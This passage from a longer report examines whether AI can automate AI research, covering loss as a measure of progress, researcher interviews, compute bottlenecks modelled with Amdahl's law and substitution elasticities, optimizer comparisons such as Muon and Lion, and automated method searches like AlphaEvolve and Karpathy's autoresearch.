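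The loss is also an imperfect measure of what developers want. Among the variants that Fedus and colleagues trained, loss predicted later scores well on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests (rank correlation 0.87), and less well on a set of factual questions (0.69). Even on SuperGLUE, the loss was badly misleading for some variants. A change called transparent attention raised the loss only from 1.838 to 1.874, but the SuperGLUE score fell from 71.7 to 54.3. An agent that looked only at the loss would have preferred this change to adaptive softmax, which raised the loss to 1.982 but scored 72.9.

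This is a problem for naive automation, but probably not a serious one. Human researchers look at the loss first and run other tests later, and an agent could do the same. The loss is right most of the time, which gives machine learning an advantage over fields where nobody agrees on what counts as progress.

### Research as software engineering

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, looks at what AI researchers actually do all day. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from February 2026 in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he asks readers to accept four premises:

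1. AI research consists of work such as optimizing complex software, designing and testing training experiments, and building interfaces to models.
2. A great deal of this work is reducible to software engineering.
3. AI models are reaching high levels of human competence, though they are not yet geniuses.
4. The leading companies are serious about automating research soon, and their researchers are truthful when they say that AI already writes much of their code.

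Ball concludes that automated AI research "of some form or another" will happen soon. He expects each leading company's effective workforce to start growing within a year or two, from thousands to tens of thousands and then to hundreds of thousands, with AI agents making up nearly all of it.

The premise about software is well supported as a description of how researchers spend their time. Owen's interviewees spent much of theirs on engineering and debugging, and coding agents had improved greatly by the time Ball wrote. But the design of an experiment is harder to check than most programming. An engineer who speeds up a program can confirm that the old and new versions produce the same output. An experiment may run without errors and still be a waste of time, because it compared the wrong things or addressed an unimportant question.

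Aschenbrenner accepts a version of this point. He notes that automating 70% of a job soon turns the other 30% into the bottleneck. He also suspects that the last 10% of an AI researcher's job may be particularly hard to automate, but guesses that this would delay things by only a couple of years.

Ball is less specific about the consequences. Automation might speed up familiar kinds of progress, or it might change the nature of AI. He reports that pessimists point to diminishing returns, since each further improvement in reliability can take ten times the computation, while optimists reply that many easy gains in efficiency remain. His premises give good reason to expect that AI agents will soon do most of the coding in AI research, but much less reason to expect that agents will decide which methods go into the next model.

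### Pachocki's essay on pretraining

Pachocki's essay, which OpenAI published in November, contains data that outsiders had not seen. He describes pretraining as building a compressor. If a model gives a token a probability of p, a program can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so a model that predicts better also compresses better. OpenAI tracks this with log-perplexity, another name for the loss.

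According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measures loss on a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. The middle column below gives e^(−loss), the geometric average of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens, assuming the loss uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
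|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | about 50% | Further transformative capabilities, not yet known |

Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. This is one reason he wants AI companies to agree not to go below a certain loss, or past limits on other measurements, until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

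Pachocki expects the greatest change of pace to come from AI systems doing algorithmic research on pretraining, based on what happened in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. When it moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, the model began solving one question after another that OpenAI's staff had long thought about. Pachocki infers that deep learning research could change just as suddenly. He concedes that it depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but says there is "a long history of simple insights being missed for years". He writes that we could "conceivably see a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" as soon as 2027, though he gives no probability.

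He is right that some advances apply ideas published years earlier. LSTMs had gates in 1997, and other researchers had used gated units in a language model by 2016, but Shazeer's paper on using them in the transformer's feed-forward blocks came out in 2020. The Muon optimizer appeared nine years after Carlson and colleagues had used the same matrix to train other models. A system that could recall the whole literature and keep searching it indefinitely might find many such connections quickly.

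But people can also be slow to adopt a method because it isn't yet worth adopting. Its advantage may appear only in models larger than anyone can yet afford to train, or it may need faster chips. In those cases, a cleverer researcher would not have made the method useful any sooner.

### The fall in OpenAI's losses

OpenAI's losses fell steeply in 2026. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and only in smaller part to automation, so it is not clear evidence that his avalanche has begun. He adds that AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models, but he doesn't say what they were.

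The fall also followed a long flat stretch. thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, and that the losses began to improve again with GPT-5.3. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an October 2025 article on the news site Transformer, offers a likely reason for the flat stretch. GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI was short of chips and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn computation into performance. Researchers at Epoch AI expected pretraining computation to grow again with GPT-6. A return to larger pretraining runs would have lowered the losses even if methods had kept improving at their old rate.

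Part of the flat stretch may be an artifact of a change in tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this. Suppose GPT-4 splits a file into 1,000 tokens and has an average loss of 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If a newer tokenizer splits the same file into 900 tokens and the new model predicts the file equally well, its total loss is still 910, but its average is 910/900, or 1.01. The new model looks worse only because the same total is averaged over fewer, longer tokens.

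Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that, according to OpenAI, the test set is small. Microsoft has since measured its MAI-2 Base model on the same data with the same tokenizer and reported a result of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. It therefore seems possible to compare different companies' models when they are tested on the same data with the same tokenizer.

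Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses of the measure. It barely reflects step-by-step reasoning, which made models far more capable. The lowest achievable loss is also unknown, and as models approach it, he expects smaller reductions in loss to correspond to larger gains in ability.

These problems also affect the link between loss and mathematical ability. thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of what happened but asks how much of the correlation exists because everything about the models improved over time. If something other than pretraining produced the jump in mathematics, loss is a poor guide to when a similar jump will happen elsewhere.

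Even if the link is solid, a sudden advance in mathematics is only weak evidence about a field that relies on experiments. An invented example gives an idea of how weak. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance of an avalanche in pretraining research in 2027. If it is coming, they would have been certain to see a jump in mathematics first. If it isn't, they would still have given that jump a 70% chance, since proofs are so much easier to check. Seeing the jump should then raise their estimate to

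0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 38%

People who thought the jump in mathematics was unlikely without general progress in research ability should change their minds more than others. A better test would be whether an AI system can propose a pretraining method that clearly lowers the loss of a leading model.

### How AI researchers divide

The most detailed recent evidence on what AI researchers think is Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven interviewees worked at leading AI companies and four had done so in the past. Nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

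Most of them took automation seriously. Twenty named it one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves. Seventeen described a similar route, in which AI first helps with programming, then becomes more autonomous and eventually makes discoveries. One company researcher made an argument close to Ball's, saying a model that is really good at coding is almost already very good at machine learning research.

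The researchers disagreed about how clear the route to automation is. Those at the leading companies mostly thought that steady improvement would be enough. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles that would take new concepts to overcome. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and described research as a giant search through the decisions that affect a model. A PhD student argued that it is hard to train a model to have groundbreaking ideas, because nobody can reliably recognize such an idea before it has succeeded.

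Fifteen participants, including optimists and sceptics, distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought AI systems could easily produce many ideas, and that the hard part would be telling the good ones from the bad. Computation came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five.

The participants explained the split between companies and universities in several ways. Company researchers said they had seen how quickly the systems improved and how often earlier objections had turned out to be wrong. Academics described a culture where people are rewarded for criticism and remember AI's broken promises. Others pointed out that strong believers are more likely to join the companies, and that the companies have a financial interest in exaggerating what their systems can do.

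These numbers are weak evidence of how common each view is among AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers using terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Only 14% of those invited took part, and people who find the subject silly were probably less likely to accept. For several of the main comparisons, Claude sorted the participants' positions into categories. Field developed the themes alone, and no second person checked the coding.

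The interviews also predate the improvement in coding agents at the end of 2025 and the mathematical results of 2026. Some of the sceptics may have changed their minds since then, especially those who doubted that AI systems could have original ideas. The two who worried about telling good ideas from bad have less reason to change their minds, because in mathematics a proof checker can do much of that sorting.

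## The case that experiments set the pace

Researchers need experiments to tell good training methods from bad ones, and some people think that experiments, not ideas, set the pace of algorithmic progress. No matter how many automated researchers a laboratory had, they would still have to share a fixed number of chips and wait for their runs to finish.

The way companies use their chips gives this view some support. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

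Runs also take time. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the steps have to happen in order. Adding chips shortens a run only up to a point, and adding researchers doesn't shorten it. At the chip speed and price assumed earlier, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter takes 17 days on 1,000 chips and costs about $820,000. Comparing two methods at five learning rates each would cost over $8 million and occupy those chips for more than five months.

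Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, limits the resulting speedup. If waiting for runs takes 20% of a project's time and everything else becomes 900 times as fast, the whole project goes only 1/(0.2 + 0.8/900) ≈ 5 times as fast.

### Gains that grow with scale

Researchers could avoid most of this waiting if small runs reliably predicted large ones. But some methods are scale-dependent, meaning their advantage grows, shrinks or vanishes as training gets larger.

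A small difference in how fast the loss falls can make a new method's advantage grow with computation. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks as C^(−0.06) with an old method and as C^(−0.09) with a new one, where C is computation. The compute-equivalent gain then grows as C^(1 − 0.06/0.09), the cube root of C. A thousandfold increase in computation makes the gain ten times as large, even though the method is unchanged.

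Gundlach and colleagues found a difference of this kind between the LSTM and the transformer. In their small models, the transformer's gain was 7.9x at a fairly high loss and 29x at a lower one. They extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and got these gains over the LSTM:

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352x |
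| Correcting the balance of parameters and text (Chinchilla) | 3.7x |
| All changes whose gain does not depend on scale | 2.6x |
| Together | about 3,360x |

Because gains multiply, it makes sense to compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. At the smallest scale, Gundlach and colleagues estimate total progress at under 100x, even after including other people's estimates for better data and tokenizers.

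Training budgets for notable models grew by about 4.1x a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this growth alone, with no new ideas, would raise a modern transformer's gain over the LSTM by about 63% a year. The same models would show no progress if measured against an ordinary transformer.

The 352x figure is uncertain because it extrapolates from models with at most 29 million parameters to a 2023 compute budget roughly 100,000 times what a 29-million-parameter model needs at 20 tokens per parameter. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two changes still account for most of the gains if the difference between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller. The Chinchilla figure also assumes that developers had been following the earlier scaling law, and for many models outsiders don't know whether they were.

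Small experiments can still be useful when a method's benefit depends on scale. The transformer was already well ahead in tiny models, so an agent that could run only those would still have adopted it. Google's researchers trained the larger of their original transformers in three and a half days on eight chips. The Chinchilla correction was harder to detect in small experiments, because the old and new rules gave similar results at the sizes in the 2020 study and diverged only at larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some methods hurt small models but help large ones.

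Cunningham and colleagues use two simple formulas to illustrate how a better method may not help until a developer has more compute. In the usual model, capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute, so better methods always help. In their extreme alternative, capability is min(A, T) × T. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect until T also rises.

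### Gains that shrink with scale

Optimizers provide the best-documented case of an advantage that seems to shrink. Inventors of new optimizers had often claimed that their methods trained models up to twice as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives, including Muon, on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The models were trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of text, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. On the smaller models, the researchers tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until no change helped, and used the results to predict good settings for the largest.

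Much of the advantage claimed for alternatives to AdamW came from comparing them with a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied recipe, correcting the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. Wen and colleagues measured speed by how much text AdamW would have needed to reach the same loss. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast on the smallest models and only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. Among models of that size trained on the most text, those trained with Muon averaged 66.98% on a set of standard tests, and those trained with AdamW averaged 67.15%. Wen and colleagues also fitted a curve to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would have a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

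Wen and colleagues trained nothing above 1.2 billion parameters, and later results don't support the prediction very well. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), ordinary Muon was again about 10% faster at 1.2 billion parameters. A variant that holds the size of the weight matrices fixed was 20% to 30% faster, and its lead grew with longer training. At 8 billion parameters, this variant finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's. But the researchers chose the settings for both 8-billion-parameter runs by hand, and the first paper had shown that untuned settings can easily reverse a ranking.

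Other researchers disagree about the size of Muon's advantage and its trend. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needs 10% to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW. The paper *Muon* (2025) reports that the optimizer needs only about half as much computation as AdamW, and that the saving grows slightly with model size. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) argues that the gains persist if developers correctly carry the settings over to larger models, as µP does for Adam. If so, the shrinking advantage may partly reflect poor settings for the larger models.

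A small test can be unrepresentative because it uses too little text, as well as because its model is too small. Wen and colleagues found that the speedups shrank with more parameters but grew with more text. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026), Muon's lead in loss also widened with more text, from 0.048 at the Chinchilla amount to 0.064 at eight times as much. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that more pretraining data can change which optimizer comes out ahead after fine-tuning.

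Large developers have used Muon anyway. *MuonAll* (2025) describes Moonlight, which was trained with Muon on 5.7 trillion tokens and has 16 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for any one token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 as other large models trained with Muon. Adoption is good evidence that Muon works at this scale but weaker evidence of how much it saves, since a developer has little reason to train the same large model again with AdamW.

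Two years after Muon appeared, researchers still disagree about whether it saves a tenth of the computation or half, even though its code and derivation are public. A set of large, carefully tuned runs would probably settle the question, but more thinking would not.

### How far labour can replace compute

Economists have a standard way to describe how well one input can stand in for another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

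F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is research compute, L is research labour by people or AI systems, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity σ measures how easily labour can replace compute. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose the weights are equal, K and L both start at 1, and AI raises labour tenfold while compute stays fixed. At σ = 0.5 both inner exponents are −1, so

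F = (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/10)^(−1) = 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8

At σ = 1, F is the square root of 10, or about 3.2. The difference becomes much larger as labour grows:

| Elasticity σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on what labour can do, but the ceiling can be too high to matter for a long time. The argument that compute will quickly stop a runaway acceleration therefore holds only if the elasticity is well below 1. At σ = 0, labour cannot replace compute at all. The same formula applies to tasks within a laboratory. Tadepalli put the ceiling at about six times human output when AI does half the tasks, but at σ = 0 it would be only twice human output, as in Amdahl's law.

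Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company buys much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, it can presumably replace one with the other. This method gave 2.58, so labour and compute looked like good substitutes. When they instead used the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, rather than raw compute, the estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On that estimate, labour can hardly replace experiments.

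The same history can support both answers, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth of its former level relative to wages, and companies respond by using 100 times as much per researcher. Use has risen 100-fold after a tenfold fall in price, so σ is 2. But suppose a frontier training run has also become 1,000 times as large. A frontier experiment then costs 100 times as much relative to wages, and each researcher gets a tenth as many. Counted in experiments, use has fallen only tenfold after a 100-fold rise in price, so σ is 0.5.

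The first estimate is therefore closer to the truth if small experiments are good enough for testing ideas, and the second is closer if researchers have to test them near the size of the final model.

The data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. The exact fraction doesn't matter much, but a change in it over time would, and keeping it constant meant assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. They treat both estimates with caution.

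Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions under which software improvements alone could cause a runaway acceleration, and these depend on whether σ is above or below 1. If it is above 1, a runaway acceleration is possible as long as new ideas do not become harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, each advance would have to make the next so much easier that even a fixed staff of humans would have produced a runaway acceleration, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

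### Getting more out of the same compute

The main reply to this argument is that better researchers would waste less compute. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about this in March 2024. They had to imagine that their company had replaced every employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times the labour. Compute for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and running the copies would use none of it.

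In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), most of the five people said the main limit was how long experiments take. They thought overall progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast, and stressed how uncertain they were. The last three columns give their estimates of how much faster experiments would go after each improvement.

| Researcher | Overall progress | No bugs | Better design | Smaller runs where possible |
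|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years' worth in 4 or 5 | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 5 years' worth in 1.5 | 1.5x to 2x | less than from fixing bugs | more than from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 60 years' worth in 3 | 2x to 5x | 2x to 4x | 10x |
| 4 | 10 years' worth in 3 or 4 | 2x to 5x | 2x to 5x | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 10 years' worth in 1 or 2 | 5% | 10% to 15% | 15% to 20% |

These are guesses from five people. Forethought found them through its own contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The guesses also don't fit together well. Researcher 5's three gains multiply to less than 1.5x, but Researcher 5 also expected progress to be five to ten times as fast over a decade. Faster coding and better ideas, which the last three columns leave out, would have to account for the rest. Even the most optimistic of the five expected 900 times the labour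 to bring only 20 times the progress.

The researchers disagreed about bugs partly because they meant different things by the word. Coding errors waste little time in large runs, because teams usually find them in smaller ones first. But one researcher also counted experiments that rested on a confused question as bugs, and thought that avoiding those would save a lot of time.

They also disagreed about choosing experiments. One thought competent researchers already do this nearly as well as possible, because noise in the results limits how much anyone can learn from past experiments. Another thought a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so an AI company might run more of the valuable ones. Better choices act as a multiplier on compute, and TasteVal, a test of research judgement, treats taste the same way. When compute is tightly limited, better judgement raises output more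 than extra researchers do. In the example with σ = 0.5, ten times the labour multiplied output by 1.8. If the AI researchers also learned three times as much from each unit of compute, output would be 4.6 times the original.

Smaller runs and early stopping are the most obvious ways to save compute, but both are risky. One interviewee pointed out that training with human feedback may do nothing for models as small as GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross more than once as the learning rate falls near the end of training, so a system that stopped whichever run was behind would sometimes discard the better optimizer. AI systems could learn when such shortcuts are safe, but only from records that pair small runs with large ones.

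Another possibility is to concentrate on improvements that need little compute. The interviewees mentioned prompting, fine-tuning and the software that lets a model work through a task in steps. Many pretraining methods may also qualify. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Half would still have been possible if developers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

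This is good evidence that researchers can invent many useful methods without large runs. But a count gives minor and major changes the same weight, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gains they reconstructed to a single change. The catalogue also covers methods that developers adopted, so it leaves out what laboratories spent on methods that failed. Among the innovations that took substantial resources, the amount required doubled every year.

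### Whether the loop can sustain itself

If AI systems can raise research output despite these limits, they will find better methods, which will produce better AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues, a group made up mostly of economists, ask when this loop would make progress accelerate without any growth in human staff or compute. In their model, that happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

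- the return to research, meaning how fast methods improve relative to the growth in research inputs
- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point of AI capability
- the number of points of capability gained when the efficiency of methods rises by a factor of e, about 2.7

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They set the return to research at 1, because methods and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. The last number is about 6.5. One more point of capability would therefore have to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

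They roughly estimate the actual increase at 9% per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point, because the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09. By this calculation, the loop is a little over half as strong as it would need to be.

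Small changes in the assumptions can reverse that conclusion. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses for training as a whole, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The loop would then already sustain itself. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it applies to labour, not total research effort. With equal weights and fixed compute, four times the labour doubles research effort at σ = 1 and raises it 1.6x at σ = 0.5. The increase per point would then be only 4% or 3%, respectively.

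The 9% is also an average over a period when AI systems became much more useful for research, so the most recent points probably matter more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

Any acceleration from AI might not last. AI systems will probably help most where results are easy to check, such as making code run faster on chips, and less in designing architectures. Some of the easily checked work has limited room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, further optimization can at most double its speed. After that, progress depends on the parts that AI has not accelerated.

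Compute will also grow. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, and the world's stock of AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3x a year. This allows more experiments, but only as fast as companies can build chips, data centres and power supplies.

Companies also have to divide their chips between experiments and AI researchers, a choice Forethought's scenario left out. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A company that believed experiments were its only constraint would not have made that change. But OpenAI did not give the starting share, and a rise from 0.01% to 1% would mean much less than one from 0.5% to 50%.

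## Methods that automated search has found

Well before capable coding agents existed, automated search discovered training methods that people went on to use. Those who expect automation soon can cite these cases, because each search tested candidates against a measurable score. But people always supplied something first, including the score. The discoveries also differ in kind. Some tune numbers such as a learning rate, while others recombine known ideas or apply one in a new setting. A new principle, such as building a language model around attention instead of recurrence, changes what later researchers work on.

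### Architecture search and evolved programs

In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google trained one neural network to design others, an approach called neural architecture search. The designer network specified an image classifier layer by layer, including details such as the number and size of its filters. Zoph and Le chose the building blocks and the range of each setting. Each classifier was then trained, and its accuracy served as the reward for training the designer network. After training 12,800 classifiers on 800 chips, they had one that nearly matched the leading human designs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

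Later searches needed far less computation, and one produced the base design of EfficientNet, a popular family of image models. In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tested how much the search algorithm contributes by drawing architectures at random from the search space of DARTS, a leading method. On a language-modelling test, random search reached a perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) of 55.5, against 55.7 for DARTS. On CIFAR-10, its error rate was 2.85%, against 2.76% for DARTS. People had defined a search space in which many designs were good, and this contributed more to the results than the search algorithm did.

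AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google published in 2020, used a much less helpful search space. Each candidate was a program with three initially empty parts, for setting up, predicting and learning. The allowed instructions were basic mathematical operations, such as adding two lists of numbers. The search repeatedly took a few programs at random, copied the most accurate one, made a random change to the copy, and discarded the oldest program. It rediscovered linear regression and then small neural networks that learn by gradient descent. But the team estimated that good programs could be as rare as one in a trillion, so the method only works when testing a program takes a tiny fraction of a second. The search also found little that researchers didn't already know.

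Google's next searches started from programs that already worked. In 2021 David So and colleagues evolved variants of the transformer and found two simple changes that made training more efficient. One squares the output of the activation function, so a unit that would have produced 3 produces 9. Karpathy's nanochat and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 models both use this squared activation, a small change but a clear case of people adopting a result of automated search.

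### The Lion optimizer

Lion is probably the best-known training method to come out of an automated search. Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google, who published it in 2023, wrote AdamW as a short program and let an evolutionary search insert, delete and alter lines. Each candidate trained small models for a few minutes. The whole search took about 3,000 days of chip time, spread over many chips. To remove programs that helped only small models, the team retested the survivors on progressively larger tasks. The winning program still contained useless steps, which people removed by hand to get this rule:

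c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

θ ← θ − η(sign(c) + λθ)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

Here θ is a weight, g is its current gradient, m is a running average of past gradients, η is the learning rate, and λ sets how strongly the rule pulls weights toward zero. Sign(c) is 1 if c is positive and −1 if it is negative, so apart from the pull toward zero, every weight moves by the same amount at each step. The usual values are 0.9 for β₁ and 0.99 for β₂.

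The rule averages the current gradient with the stored average m twice, in different proportions. The gradient counts for 10% of c, which sets the direction of the step, but only 1% of the new stored average. Suppose m is 0.02 and a large gradient of −0.3 arrives. Then c is 0.018 − 0.03 = −0.012, and the weight moves up, although the earlier gradients alone would have moved it down. The stored average only falls to 0.0198 − 0.003 = 0.0168, so it stays positive. Lion also saves memory by storing one running average per weight, where Adam stores two.

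Chen and his colleagues reported that Lion reduced the compute needed to pretrain some image models by up to fivefold, with smaller gains on language. Google used Lion in its search advertising, and MosaicML trained its language model MPT-7B with it, but Lion did not replace AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives and found that Lion did about as well as a carefully tuned AdamW.

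Researchers had already studied optimizers that use only the sign of an averaged gradient, and Bernstein and Newhouse's theory explains why such a step makes sense. Lion recombines existing ideas, and the search's one useful addition was to use separate averages for the step and the memory. Apparently nobody had found this detail before, although a human easily could have.

### Language models as the source of changes

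Most random changes to a program break it, so a search that relies on them wastes most of its attempts. A language model can generate changes that usually run and that resemble what a programmer might try. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is the best-known system that uses a language model this way.

One of its tasks was to speed up matrix multiplication in Gemini's training. A chip multiplies large matrices in small blocks that fit into its fast memory, and the best block size depends on the shape of the matrices. Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing it. One loop of the search went like this:

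1. Engineers supplied the existing rule as starting code, marked the lines that AlphaEvolve could change, and wrote a function to measure a candidate's speed on real chips.
2. The system took a high-scoring program from its database and put it into a prompt, along with other past programs and their scores.
3. A Gemini model wrote a change to the program.
4. The evaluator ran the new program and measured its speed.
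5. The program and its score went into the database, where good programs were more likely to become the starting point for later changes.

The resulting rule made these operations 23% faster on average, including on matrix shapes kept out of the search, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Both figures would hold if the operations took up about 5% of training time. A 1% saving is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.01x, which is small but saves $1 million on a training run that costs $100 million. Because the faster program computes the same products, Google also avoided the main problem with small tests, which is checking whether an improvement in loss will carry over to a larger model.

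Anthropic gives each new model the similar task of speeding up a program that trains a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. The rise from 3x to 52x is good evidence that models have become much better at this kind of engineering. But a 52-fold speedup is possible only when the starting code is very slow, and no search will speed up Gemini's code that much because experts had already worked on it for years.

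### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

DiscoRL, which Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in October 2025, searched for a reinforcement learning rule, which is a rule for how an agent learns from rewards. Human-designed rules usually have the agent predict its future reward and then favour actions that turn out better than predicted. In DiscoRL, a second neural network replaces most of the human-designed rule. It receives a stretch of the agent's experience and outputs targets for the agent's actions and for several predictions, some of which have no meaning fixed in advance, and the agent trains toward those targets. The outer loop then adjusts the second network so that agents trained by it earn more reward.

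This search ran on 57 Atari games, using about a thousand chip cores for under three days. The resulting rule beat the published human-designed rules on those games. It also did well in games outside the search, and a version discovered on 103 environments did even better. These results are stronger evidence of transfer than most automated searches provide.

People still supplied the overall structure, including the idea that a rule should output targets, and some of the predictions had standard meanings. The discovered rule is a set of network weights instead of a formula, which makes it hard to understand and extend. The team found that some of the invented predictions anticipated large rewards in ways that the usual quantities did not, so DiscoRL may contain something like a new principle. But games are very different from language-model training, and success in one is little evidence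 of success in the other.

### Agents that edit a whole training program

Karpathy's autoresearch uses about the simplest search possible. It keeps each edit to nanochat that lowers the loss in a five-minute run. In March 2026 Karpathy left it running for about two days on a 12-layer model, and it tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. He reported that these changes, combined, also helped a 24-layer model, cutting the time to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a speedup of about 1.12x.

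Most of these changes were tuning or repairs. For example, the agent adjusted the settings of AdamW's running averages and found that one attention step lacked a multiplier. The result is still impressive because Karpathy had already tuned the program by hand. However, the larger model was only twice as deep, so it was a mild test of whether the changes transfer.

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, give a much fuller record of such a search. They ran agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on three public training programs:

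| Task | Score and limits | Start | End | Trials | Improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | Error in predicting text; 16 MB and ten minutes of training on eight H100 chips | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | 900 | 36 |
| NanoChat-D12 | Average on a set of language tests; 90 minutes on eight H100 chips | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | 200 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | Seconds of training needed for 96% accuracy | 26.36 | 25.15 | 97 | 4 |

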